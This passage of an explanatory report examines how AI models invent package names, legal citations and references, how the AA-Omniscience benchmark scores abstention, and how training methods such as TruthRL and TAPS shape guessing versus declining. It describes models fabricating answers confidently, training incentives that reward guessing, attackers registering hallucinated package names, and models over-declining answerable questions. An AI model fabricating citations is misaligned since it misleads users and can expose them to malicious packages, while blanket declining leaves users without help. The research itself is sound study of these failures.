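GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest share of replies containing an invented package name, but the highest share of invented names among those it wrote. It often declined to write code, which kept many replies free of package names but did not make the names it did write more reliable. The model ran with minimal reasoning, which may have affected both figures. The rates per reply are lower than the rates per name because many answers named no package. On average, each model named fewer than one package per reply, so errors had little chance to accumulate within a reply.

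Unlike DOIs, package names consist of meaningful words, and different models often invent the same ones. All five models invented the same 104 names, 54 of which differed from a real package's name by one character. Churilov suggests that tutorials often use a package's informal name, or that models extend a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. Both explanations fit a model that has learned about the package but not its registered name.

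Because of this overlap, an attacker can register a name that models tend to invent and wait for programmers to install the package. Within about six months, people had registered real packages under 25 of the 2,282 invented names in the study, and at least one of those packages was malicious. Publishing some of the names had no detectable effect on how many of them people registered, but the comparison was so small that it could rule out only a large increase.

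In the earlier study that Churilov repeated, the open-weight models of 2024 invented 21.7% of package names on average, and commercial models invented 5.2%. The 2026 rates are much lower than the open-weight average and close to the commercial one. The questions have been public since January 2025, so some models may have seen them in training, which would make the 2026 rates too low.

The wording of a prompt also affects how often models invent package names. Raj and Sahu used 300 prompts to test coding models that run on a user's own computer. The models invented names at rates of 0% to 10% on routine tasks and 40% to 73% on prompts designed to elicit a nonexistent package. A programmer who asks for a specialised package by describing what it should do may unintentionally write the second kind of prompt.

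### Case citations and statutes

Lawyers' requests carry a similar expectation, because a legal argument normally needs authority to support it. *Who Checks the Citations? (2026)* gave eight generations of ChatGPT models 92 legal drafting tasks and measured the share of citations that were hallucinated. The rate did not fall steadily across generations, and GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations significantly more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The result does not cover the models OpenAI has released since, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model invents fewer cases.

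Search tools reduce such errors without eliminating them. *Commit or Abstain? (2026)* cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, even though they retrieved documents before answering. The figure for general-purpose models was at least 58%. Both figures include false statements about the law as well as invented cases.

Models seem to cite court decisions less reliably than legislation. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam (2026)*, a law graduate checked the authorities cited by o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Of the precedents they cited, 66.9% were hallucinated, compared with 14.8% of the laws. This fits the pattern for famous and obscure papers, since a country's main statutes appear in legal writing far more often than a typical court decision does.

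The best recent models almost never invent legislation. *NitiBench+ (2026)*, a test of 33 models on Thai law, found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2% of the statutory citations they gave from memory. GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%, and a version with further legal training invented 11.1%.

Of the 19,815 invented citations across all the models, 16,209 named a law that does not exist, and two small Nemotron models produced most of those. The other 3,606 cited a nonexistent section of a real law. That number is lower partly because sections are usually numbered in sequence, so a model that guesses a number will often cite a real section with the wrong content. The test doesn't count these mismatched citations as invented, so even an invention rate of 0.2% does not mean that 99.8% of the citations were right.

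## How abstention differs between companies and between their models

People often describe declining to answer as a company trait, calling Claude models cautious and GPT or Gemini models ready to guess. Much of the evidence for this comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of short factual questions from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its ranking has changed several times in a year, and limited evidence suggests that it is a poor guide to how models handle references.

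### What AA-Omniscience asks and how it scores

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science and mathematics. An automated system based on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, discarded ambiguous ones and kept those that only an expert would be likely to answer. Each question has one short, exact answer, such as the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

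The models answer from memory, without web search. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so they have explicit permission to decline. A second language model then puts each reply into one of four groups. For the coal question, they work like this:

- *Correct*: "24.8".
- *Partially correct*: "25", which is right but not detailed enough.
- *Incorrect*: "28.0".
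- *Not attempted*: the model says that it isn't certain of the value.

The grading is lenient about hedging. If a model says it does not know who proposed a thought experiment and then offers two possible names, the reply counts as not attempted. A similar reply about a reference would give the reader two names, at least one of them wrong. But the grading is strict about identifiers, so a model that gives a software version as 1.5 when the answer is 1.5.0 gets the question wrong.

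Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. Jackson and colleagues report three scores:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, and declining leaves it unchanged. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more likely to be right than wrong, which is a low bar for references. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study.

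The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is easy to misread as the share of all answers that are wrong. A rate of 80% means that, of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 80% and declined or gave a partial answer to the other 20%.

### A worked example

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. In its review of the model that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it an accuracy of 67.2% and a hallucination rate of 72.6%, and reported that it attempted 93.4% of the questions. For every 100 questions, this works out as follows:

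- It answered 67.2 correctly, which leaves 32.8.
- It answered 72.6% of those 32.8 wrongly, or 23.8.
- It declined 6.6, the share that it did not attempt.
- The remaining 2.4 were partially correct.

The net score is 67.2 − 23.8 = 43.4, which matches the 43 shown for the model on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard that month. Dividing the 23.8 wrong answers by the 93.4 attempts gives an error rate of 25.5% among the questions the model answered, compared with its hallucination rate of nearly 73%.

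The previous version, Claude Fable 5, had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so it answered about 22 in 100 questions wrong. Fable 5.1's hallucination rate was nine percentage points higher, but it gave fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions. It also gave nearly two more right answers, so the two models' net scores were level. As a model learns more, the denominator of the hallucination rate shrinks, so the same number of errors produces a higher rate.

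The hallucination rate can mislead someone choosing between models. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had an accuracy of 61% and a net score of 37 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, which implies about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of roughly 62%. That rate was lower than Fable 5.1's, and Opus 5 declined to answer about twice as often. But both models got about 24 questions in 100 wrong, and because Opus 5 attempted fewer, about 27% of its answers were wrong, compared with 25.5% for Fable 5.1.

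The scores for the Fable models also include some answers from other models, because Anthropic's safety system can pass a flagged request to an Opus model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of the tasks it used to evaluate Fable 5. Most were scientific questions, some of them from AA-Omniscience. These requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, which declined more than half the requests in the 26-model test, so part of Fable 5's apparent caution may have come from Opus 4.8.

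The hallucination rate, like the all-response rate, falls when a model declines questions at random. If a model that gets 50 questions right and 50 wrong declines half of all questions at random, its hallucination rate drops from 100% to 33% (25 wrong answers out of the 75 questions it didn't answer correctly), but half of its answers are still wrong and its net score is still zero.

### The order in November 2025

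When Artificial Analysis launched the test, Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates. The launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributes Anthropic's lead in the net score to those low rates, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to higher accuracy. The table converts the published percentages into answers per 100 questions. The last column leaves out partial answers because their number is not available for each model.

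| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Hallucination rate | Wrong, among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was at the low end of the hallucination ranking and GPT-5 was at the high end, but more than half of the answers each model gave were wrong. Haiku 4.5 lacked the answers to many more questions, so it had many more to decline. It gave less than half as many answers as GPT-5, both right and wrong. A user who wanted to avoid errors would have preferred Haiku 4.5, but its low hallucination rate didn't make the answers it gave more trustworthy.

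Anthropic's lead fits an earlier comparison. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on factual questions without web access, including questions about people's lives, and they declined up to 70%. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, declined less often and gave more wrong answers. OpenAI credited the Claude models with some awareness of their own uncertainty, but noted that they were often wrong when they did answer and that declining so often made them less useful. AA-Omniscience found the same pattern three months later with different questions and newer models.

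By then, OpenAI's models already differed greatly among themselves. The system card for GPT-5, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, includes results on SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini, which succeeded o4-mini as OpenAI's small reasoning model after only a few months, declined to answer more than half the time. This would have been hard to predict from o4-mini alone. The newer model's accuracy was two percentage points lower than o4-mini's, and its error rate was 49 points lower. If both models could recall about the same facts, nearly all the questions the newer model declined were ones it would have got wrong.

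### How the order changed

The leaders at four dates were as follows:

| Date | Version | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | 1 | Claude Haiku 4.5, 26% | Grok 4, 39% | Claude Opus 4.1, 4.8 |
| Apr 2026 | 1 | Grok 4.20, 17% | GPT-5.5, 57% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 33 |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | MiniCPM5-1B, 1% | Claude Fable 5.1, 67% | GPT-6 Astra, 44 |
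| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 |

xAI's improvement was the most striking in the first half of the year. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64% at launch. By April 2026, two Grok 4.20 models had the lowest rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, at 17% and 22%. A model from the Chinese company Xiaomi came third with 25%, and no Claude model was in the lowest three.

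The September leader, MiniCPM5-1B, has only about one billion parameters, so it can store few of the expert facts that the test covers. It almost certainly reached its 1% hallucination rate by declining nearly every question, although the leaderboard's summary does not give its accuracy. Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its overall Intelligence Index, where accuracy counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A program that answered "I don't know" to every question would earn the full 5%.

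Google's models changed even more than xAI's. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025 shortly after the test, had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. It entered the net-score ranking in first place with 13 points, which The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributes mainly to its accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash was even more likely to guess, with a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*.

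Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had almost the same accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in March 2026, at 55%, but a net score of 33. It therefore got about 22 questions in 100 wrong, compared with about 40 for Gemini 3 Pro, and its hallucination rate was roughly 49%. Because both models were asked the same questions, this is some of the clearest evidence that a company can make a model guess less without an obvious loss of correct answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro may still have declined some questions that Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly, with newly learned facts making up for the loss in accuracy.

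In the November 2026 copy of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% and 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%, or 22 of the 32 questions it did not answer correctly. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be from about 65% to 73%.

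The same approach gives Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy. If *A* is the accuracy in per cent, its net score is

54 = A − 0.11 × (100 − A)

and *A* comes to about 59%. For every 100 questions, the two models then compare like this:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Wrong | 5 | 22 |
| Declined or partial | 37 | 10 |
| Wrong, among right and wrong answers | 7% | 24% |

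The first column adds up to 101 because of rounding. Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true of a brainstorming session but is unlikely for a reference list that nobody will check.

Gemini 4 Argon probably achieved its 4% by leaving many questions unanswered. Its net score wasn't among the top three, so it must have been no more than about 46. Since the model made so few errors, its accuracy must have been no higher than about 49%, and it must have declined or only partly answered at least roughly half the questions.

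The change to version 1.1 makes the last row of the table of leaders hard to compare with the others. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones. It also replaced the grading model, and it warns against comparing scores directly across the two versions. The difference between Grok 4.20's 17% and Argon's 4% may therefore be partly due to the different questions. The comparison between Argon and Fable 5.1 doesn't have this problem, because both were tested on version 1.1.

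### Whether the order holds for references

AA-Omniscience provides little direct evidence about citations. Jackson and colleagues designed the questions to avoid details of particular sources, such as page numbers and publication data, except where a field like law requires them. A model could therefore do well on the test without being able to recall any DOIs.

Naser's audit of 69,557 references included Claude Haiku 4.5, the model with the lowest hallucination rate at AA-Omniscience's launch. Naser asked ten models for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. Software compared each reference with three scholarly databases and gave it a match score from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title and 20% each on the authors and year. Naser's main results count every reference with a score below 80 as hallucinated, but the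 audit also gives results for a cut-off of 65. A selection of the models shows how much this matters:

| Model | References listed | Scored below 80 | Scored below 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
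| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

With the stricter cut-off, Claude Haiku 4.5 came last and GPT-5-mini came first, nearly the reverse of what AA-Omniscience's launch results for the two companies would suggest. Haiku 4.5 also did worse than Haiku 3.5, the model it replaced, while GPT-5-mini did much better than GPT-4o-mini. Naser concludes that a newer model from the same company isn't necessarily more accurate.

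But the stricter cut-off exaggerates the differences. When Naser had a model with web search check 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, it classified 71 as real. Many of the references that the main results count as hallucinated therefore point to real papers but get some details wrong. The looser cut-off comes closer to measuring fabrication. By that measure, Haiku 4.5 is second to last, just ahead of Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the ten models' rates range only from 9.3% to 23.8%.

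In the audit, 74.1% of references scored below 80 when the request was for recent papers, compared with 55.0% when it was for seminal ones. Both figures are higher than the rate for the whole dataset, which is 41.7% (29,028 out of 69,557), so they can't cover all the references. They probably describe references from memory, because only those requests came in recent and seminal versions, while the overall rate also includes a task in which the models chose five papers from a list that Naser supplied. The direction of the difference between recent and seminal papers is more reliable than its size, because all ten models did worse on recent papers.

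This mixture of tasks also affects how to read GPT-5-mini's result. Its short lists may be a sign of partial abstention, but the number of responses suggests something more extreme. Each model gave 1,515 responses, or five sets of 303. Two sets asked for at least eight references from memory, and one asked for an explanation without any citations. If the other two asked for five choices from a list, a model that did exactly as it was told would have produced

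606 × 8 + 606 × 5 = 7,878 references.

GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 3.5, Mistral Small 3 and Llama 4 Maverick all came within 3% of that total, so the reconstruction is probably about right. The list task alone would account for 3,030 references. GPT-5-mini produced 3,555 in all, which would leave only 525, less than one for each request that asked for at least eight references. Most of its references would then be copied from a list, so its low hallucination rate would be very weak evidence about its memory.

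It isn't clear why GPT-5-mini gave so few references from memory. Naser told the models to cite only papers they were confident existed, but also to list at least eight. GPT-5-mini may have followed the first instruction and declined almost every request, which would fit the high rate of declining in OpenAI's system card for what is essentially the same model. Or many of its replies may have been empty, since a reasoning model can use up its token allowance before it starts to write an answer. By the same calculation, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave about six references from memory per request. It seems to have declined some requests or listed slightly fewer than eight papers, but it mostly complied.

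The audit is therefore good evidence that Haiku 4.5's caution on factual questions did not extend to lists of references, but weak evidence that GPT-5-mini recalls references better than the other models. A fair comparison would leave out the references chosen from lists and report how many requests each model declined.

### What the companies' guidelines say

The four companies have published different amounts about how their models should handle uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, gives a rough order of outcomes from best to worst:

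1. a confident right answer;
2. a hedged right answer;
3. no answer;
4. a hedged wrong answer;
5. a confident wrong answer.

The Model Spec's ranking of outcomes places declining in the middle, as AA-Omniscience's net score does. But a model has to decide whether to answer before it knows which outcome it will get, and the ranking doesn't set how likely an answer must be to be correct before the model should give it. The Model Spec also favours hedging when the model has a reasonable guess, which doesn't suit references.

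Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should be calibrated and acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant. The constitution also treats unhelpful answers as having real downsides, so it isn't a general instruction to decline. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app are mostly about harmful content. They cover factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, which would leave out most invented references.

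xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 sets a limit on dishonesty, using a benchmark called MASK. That benchmark tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe. A model that has no belief about a paper's DOI and makes one up is doing something different, so a good MASK score is no assurance that it will decline.

None of these documents sets a target for how often a model should decline, and they are a poor guide to what a particular model will do. Anthropic released both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 after it published the 2026 constitution, but only Opus 4.8 declined often in the 26-model test.

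### Company, release or task

If how often a model declines to answer depended mainly on the company that made it, models from the same company would behave alike, and a new model would resemble the one before it. Results from 2025 give this some support. Claude models declined most often in the joint exercise and had the three lowest hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience a few months later. The BibTeX study is also weakly consistent with it, since Claude left slightly more fields blank and GPT-5 fabricated slightly more.

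The differences between releases are much larger. Google's hallucination rate fell from 88% to about 49% between one Pro model and the next, and then to 11% or less with Gemini 4, though on a different set of questions. Anthropic's rose from 48% for Claude Opus 4.1 to about 69% for Fable 5.1. Some of that increase comes from a smaller denominator, the number of questions the model can't answer correctly, because Fable 5.1 gives fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Opus 4.1 did. But Fable 5.1 also declines a smaller share of those questions. Anyone who chose a Claude model in late 2026 for its reputation for declining was relying on results from models that Anthropic had since replaced.

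The task makes a large difference even when the model stays the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 appears in several of the tests:

| Task | How often Claude Haiku 4.5 did not give a full answer |
|---|---|
| Expert factual questions, with explicit permission to decline | About 62% declined or partial |
| One missing reference, with every field requested | 14.9% declined |
| Programming questions that call for packages | 1.3% declined or without usable code |

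The measures and the difficulty of the questions differ, so the table can't show how much each cause contributes to the gap. The instructions probably account for part of it, since AA-Omniscience told the model that declining was better than a wrong answer, while the reference test asked for a complete citation. On the programming questions, GPT-5.4-mini declined or gave no usable code far more often than Haiku 4.5, which reverses the usual order.

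xAI's models provide a less direct comparison. In April 2026, when Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, xAI also released Grok 4.3. In the 26-model test, Grok 4.3 almost never declined and often fabricated references. The two Grok models may differ from each other, so this doesn't prove that a single model switched from caution to guessing. It does make a company's place on the leaderboard a poor basis for predicting how its models will handle references.

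The release and the task seem to matter more than the company. The 26-model test did not include Gemini 4 Argon or Claude Fable 5.1. Argon's 4% makes it promising for requests where an error would have serious consequences, but Haiku 4.5 was also the most cautious model on the leaderboard in November 2025, and it still fabricated a reference in about a third of its responses when asked for one.

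## How training makes models guess or decline

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months apart, and only Opus 4.8 often declined to supply a reference. The most likely cause of the difference is a change in training. Outsiders can't see how Anthropic trained either model, but researchers have trained smaller models under different scoring rules and measured how often each one declines.

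Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, partly by giving it good replies to imitate and partly by rewarding replies that score well. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that pretraining makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that post-training often rewards the model for continuing to make them.

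### Errors that come from predicting text

Kalai and colleagues link writing to a simpler task, sorting true statements from false ones. Take a pile of statements in which half are true and half are errors picked at random. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If the model sorts a share *m* of the pile wrongly, then its rate of false statements when it writes freely satisfies

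error rate ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

Here V and E are the numbers of true and false statements, and δ measures miscalibration, which pretraining tends to keep small. For a DOI, V/E is close to zero because far more strings are wrong than right. A model that misclassified 10% of such statements as true or false would therefore produce false ones at least about 20% of the time.

A model can learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows rules, but birthdays follow no pattern, so the model has to have seen each one. For facts like these, which include the DOIs of rarely cited papers, the minimum error rate depends on how many appear only once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining. The argument draws on a statistical method that uses the share of items seen once to estimate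 the share not seen at all.

The bound would not apply to a model that replied "I don't know" to everything, but such a model would be useless at predicting text. Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline only when it lacks the fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that this needn't require a large model. A small model that can't read Māori can easily decline a question in Māori, while a model that can read a little has to estimate whether that is enough to answer.

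### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours a guess

Suppose that a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, the expected scores are

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

decline: 0

If a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, guessing never lowers a model's score, and it raises the score on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries. A guessed DOI is right far less often, but it still can't score less than a blank.

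Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an honest "I don't know" may still score below a passable answer with invented details.

Because a benchmark doesn't train a model by itself, the argument depends on developers using similar scoring in training or choosing between versions of a model by their benchmark results. Both are plausible, but Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much either contributes to fabrication.

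In an early phase of their study, Terven and colleagues trained three models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, using either a right-or-wrong reward or one that penalised mistakes. They then tested the models on two sets of factual questions with a score that also penalised mistakes. The models trained with the penalty did better in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question, which is unsurprising because their training used much the same rule as the test. But in five of the six cases they still scored slightly below a system that declined every question, so removing the incentive to guess had not taught them which questions to answer.

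### How large the penalty must be

Now let a wrong answer cost *k* points, while a right one still earns 1 and declining earns 0. The expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)k

which is positive when p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds some threshold *t*, set k/(1 + k) equal to t and solve for k:

k = t/(1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer | Points lost for a wrong answer |
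|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3. Terven and colleagues used the same scoring rule on a different scale.

AA-Omniscience's net score gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model gains on average by answering only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If each reference were 99% likely to be right, nine in ten lists of ten references would contain no inventions. Raising the threshold to 99% would require a penalty of 99 points for each wrong answer.

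OpenAI illustrates the incentive with the SimpleQA results of o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini, the newer model that declined about half the questions. Their totals per 100 questions depend heavily on the penalty:

| Points lost for a wrong answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 |
| 1 | −51 | −4 |
| 9 | −651 | −212 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, o4-mini scores higher. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer puts GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead, because o4-mini gave two more right answers but 49 more wrong ones. However, with a penalty of a full point or more, GPT-5-thinking-mini would also have scored higher by declining every question, since 54% of the answers it gave were wrong.

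Kalai and colleagues propose that test questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer and the matching confidence threshold, and that the main benchmarks should adopt this scoring. They think a few extra hallucination tests would make little difference while hundreds of other tests reward guessing. If the penalty is not stated, a model that guesses often may score best under a small penalty and a cautious model under a large one, so neither is best overall. Stating the threshold could in principle let one model adapt to any penalty. They call this behavioural calibration, and anyone can check for it by comparing a model's accuracy and error rate at different thresholds.

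So far, models adapt poorly to stated thresholds. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* found that a stated threshold barely changed how often open-weight models declined. Training models to follow the threshold helped little in the main experiment by Terven and colleagues. When they raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of TriviaQA questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points for a version of Qwen3-14B whose training reward followed the threshold, and by 2.2 points for a version whose reward ignored it.

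The proposal also covers only the decision whether to answer at all, but references would need a separate score for each field. A grader could give a point for a correct DOI, a penalty for a false one and nothing for a blank. A model unsure of the DOI could then leave it blank and still earn credit for a correct title and journal.

### Teaching a model to say that it doesn't know

One way to teach a model to decline is to train it on examples of declining. *R-Tuning* (2023) introduced an influential version of this approach. Its main method taught a model to state how sure it was along with its answer. A variant taught the model to refuse when it didn't know the answer, and models trained that way declined nearly all questions in sets of unanswerable ones. Refusing suits references better than hedging does.

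Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested a version of R-Tuning that works as follows:

1. Ask the model each training question 256 times, with some randomness.
2. If none of the 256 answers is right, replace the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".
3. Train the model to imitate the resulting set of questions and answers.

A question keeps its answer in the training data if the model gets it right once in 256 tries, so the model is trained to answer some questions that it nearly always gets wrong. The labels also reflect what one model knew at one time, so they go out of date if the developer trains it further.

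TruthRL, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A right answer earns +1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1. For each question the model produces a group of responses, and the training compares each response with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

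Suppose a group has one response that declines and one that is wrong. If the reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, both responses get −1. Both rewards equal the group average, so the model doesn't learn which response is better. With the three-way reward, the mean is −0.5, so declining has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has −1. If the second response had been right, declining would have had an advantage of −1. In larger groups, declining has a positive advantage whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the same 50% threshold.

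Wei and colleagues compared these methods on four sets of factual questions. The averages below are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without access to documents. The last two columns are derived from the published figures.

| Further training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Imitating correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 79% |
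| Right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
| R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

The right-or-wrong reward almost eliminated declining, as the incentive argument predicts. The model got more questions right but also more wrong. R-Tuning and TruthRL both cut wrong answers by about four-fifths, but TruthRL kept nearly twice as many right answers.

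On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R-Tuning raised the share of declined questions from about 15% to 47%, yet 63% of the remaining answers were wrong, compared with 62% before. Those answers were no more reliable than if the model had declined questions at random. TruthRL lowered that error rate to 40%, a large improvement, though a reference list with that many errors would still be very poor.

### Better answers or better decisions about answering

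TruthRL changes both how well a model answers and when it declines. Zhang and colleagues compared TruthRL-trained models with a filter on the original models' answers, at the same share of questions answered, using three models and three sets of factual questions.

When the filter used semantic entropy, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 84.3% for the questions that TruthRL declined. On average, the two were equally good at choosing what to decline. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from better answers, which lowered its error rate by about 5 percentage points.

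If that is so, a developer can train for accuracy alone and leave declining to a separate program. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They first trained each model with a right-or-wrong reward, which makes models stop declining. Then they added a component that estimates how likely a finished answer is to be right and withholds it if the estimate is too low. Their best estimator overall was a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

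At matched coverage, TAPS with a probe had a lower average error rate than all three methods of training a model to abstain:

- 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL;
- 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning;
- 9.4 points lower than UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method that adjusts its rewards as training proceeds.

TAPS narrowly outperformed TruthRL, doing better in 17 of 27 comparisons. Its whole advantage came from Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, where its error rate was about 5 points lower. On the other two models, its error rate was 0.3 points higher on average.

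Control over coverage is a stronger argument for a separate selector. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL that earned −0.5, 0 or +0.5 points for declining. If *r* is that reward, answering pays when

p − (1 − p) > r, or p > (1 + r)/2

so the three versions should have answered at confidence levels above 25%, 50% and 75%. Their coverage should have differed a lot. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, it varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, it moved by about 7 points in the wrong direction, and the version with the largest reward for declining answered the most questions. With TAPS, a developer can change coverage by moving a threshold, without training the model again.

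Comparing responses within groups may partly explain why trained models settle into a narrow range. Terven and colleagues note that if every response in a group is an answer, a higher threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the group average cancels the change. The model gets a signal about the penalty for answering only when some responses in the group decline and others don't.

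A selector also did better in their own experiments. On TriviaQA, averaged over two thresholds, a filter based on Qwen3-14B's own recalibrated confidence answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The separately trained selector answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. Their changes to reinforcement learning gave inconclusive results, although those runs took about 24 hours in total, compared with about 2 for the selector runs. These results don't rule out reinforcement learning, because TruthRL used different data and a different grading method.

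Neither study involved requests for references, and both used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones. A selector for references would have to judge each item in a list separately. It would also need refitting after every round of training, because Zhang and colleagues found that training for accuracy often weakened a model's own confidence signals, especially in Llama.

### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

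Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them for reaching a known correct answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects whether models decline to answer. They assembled 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks how much medicine to give it. For mathematics and science, they took ordinary test problems and deleted the information before the final question.

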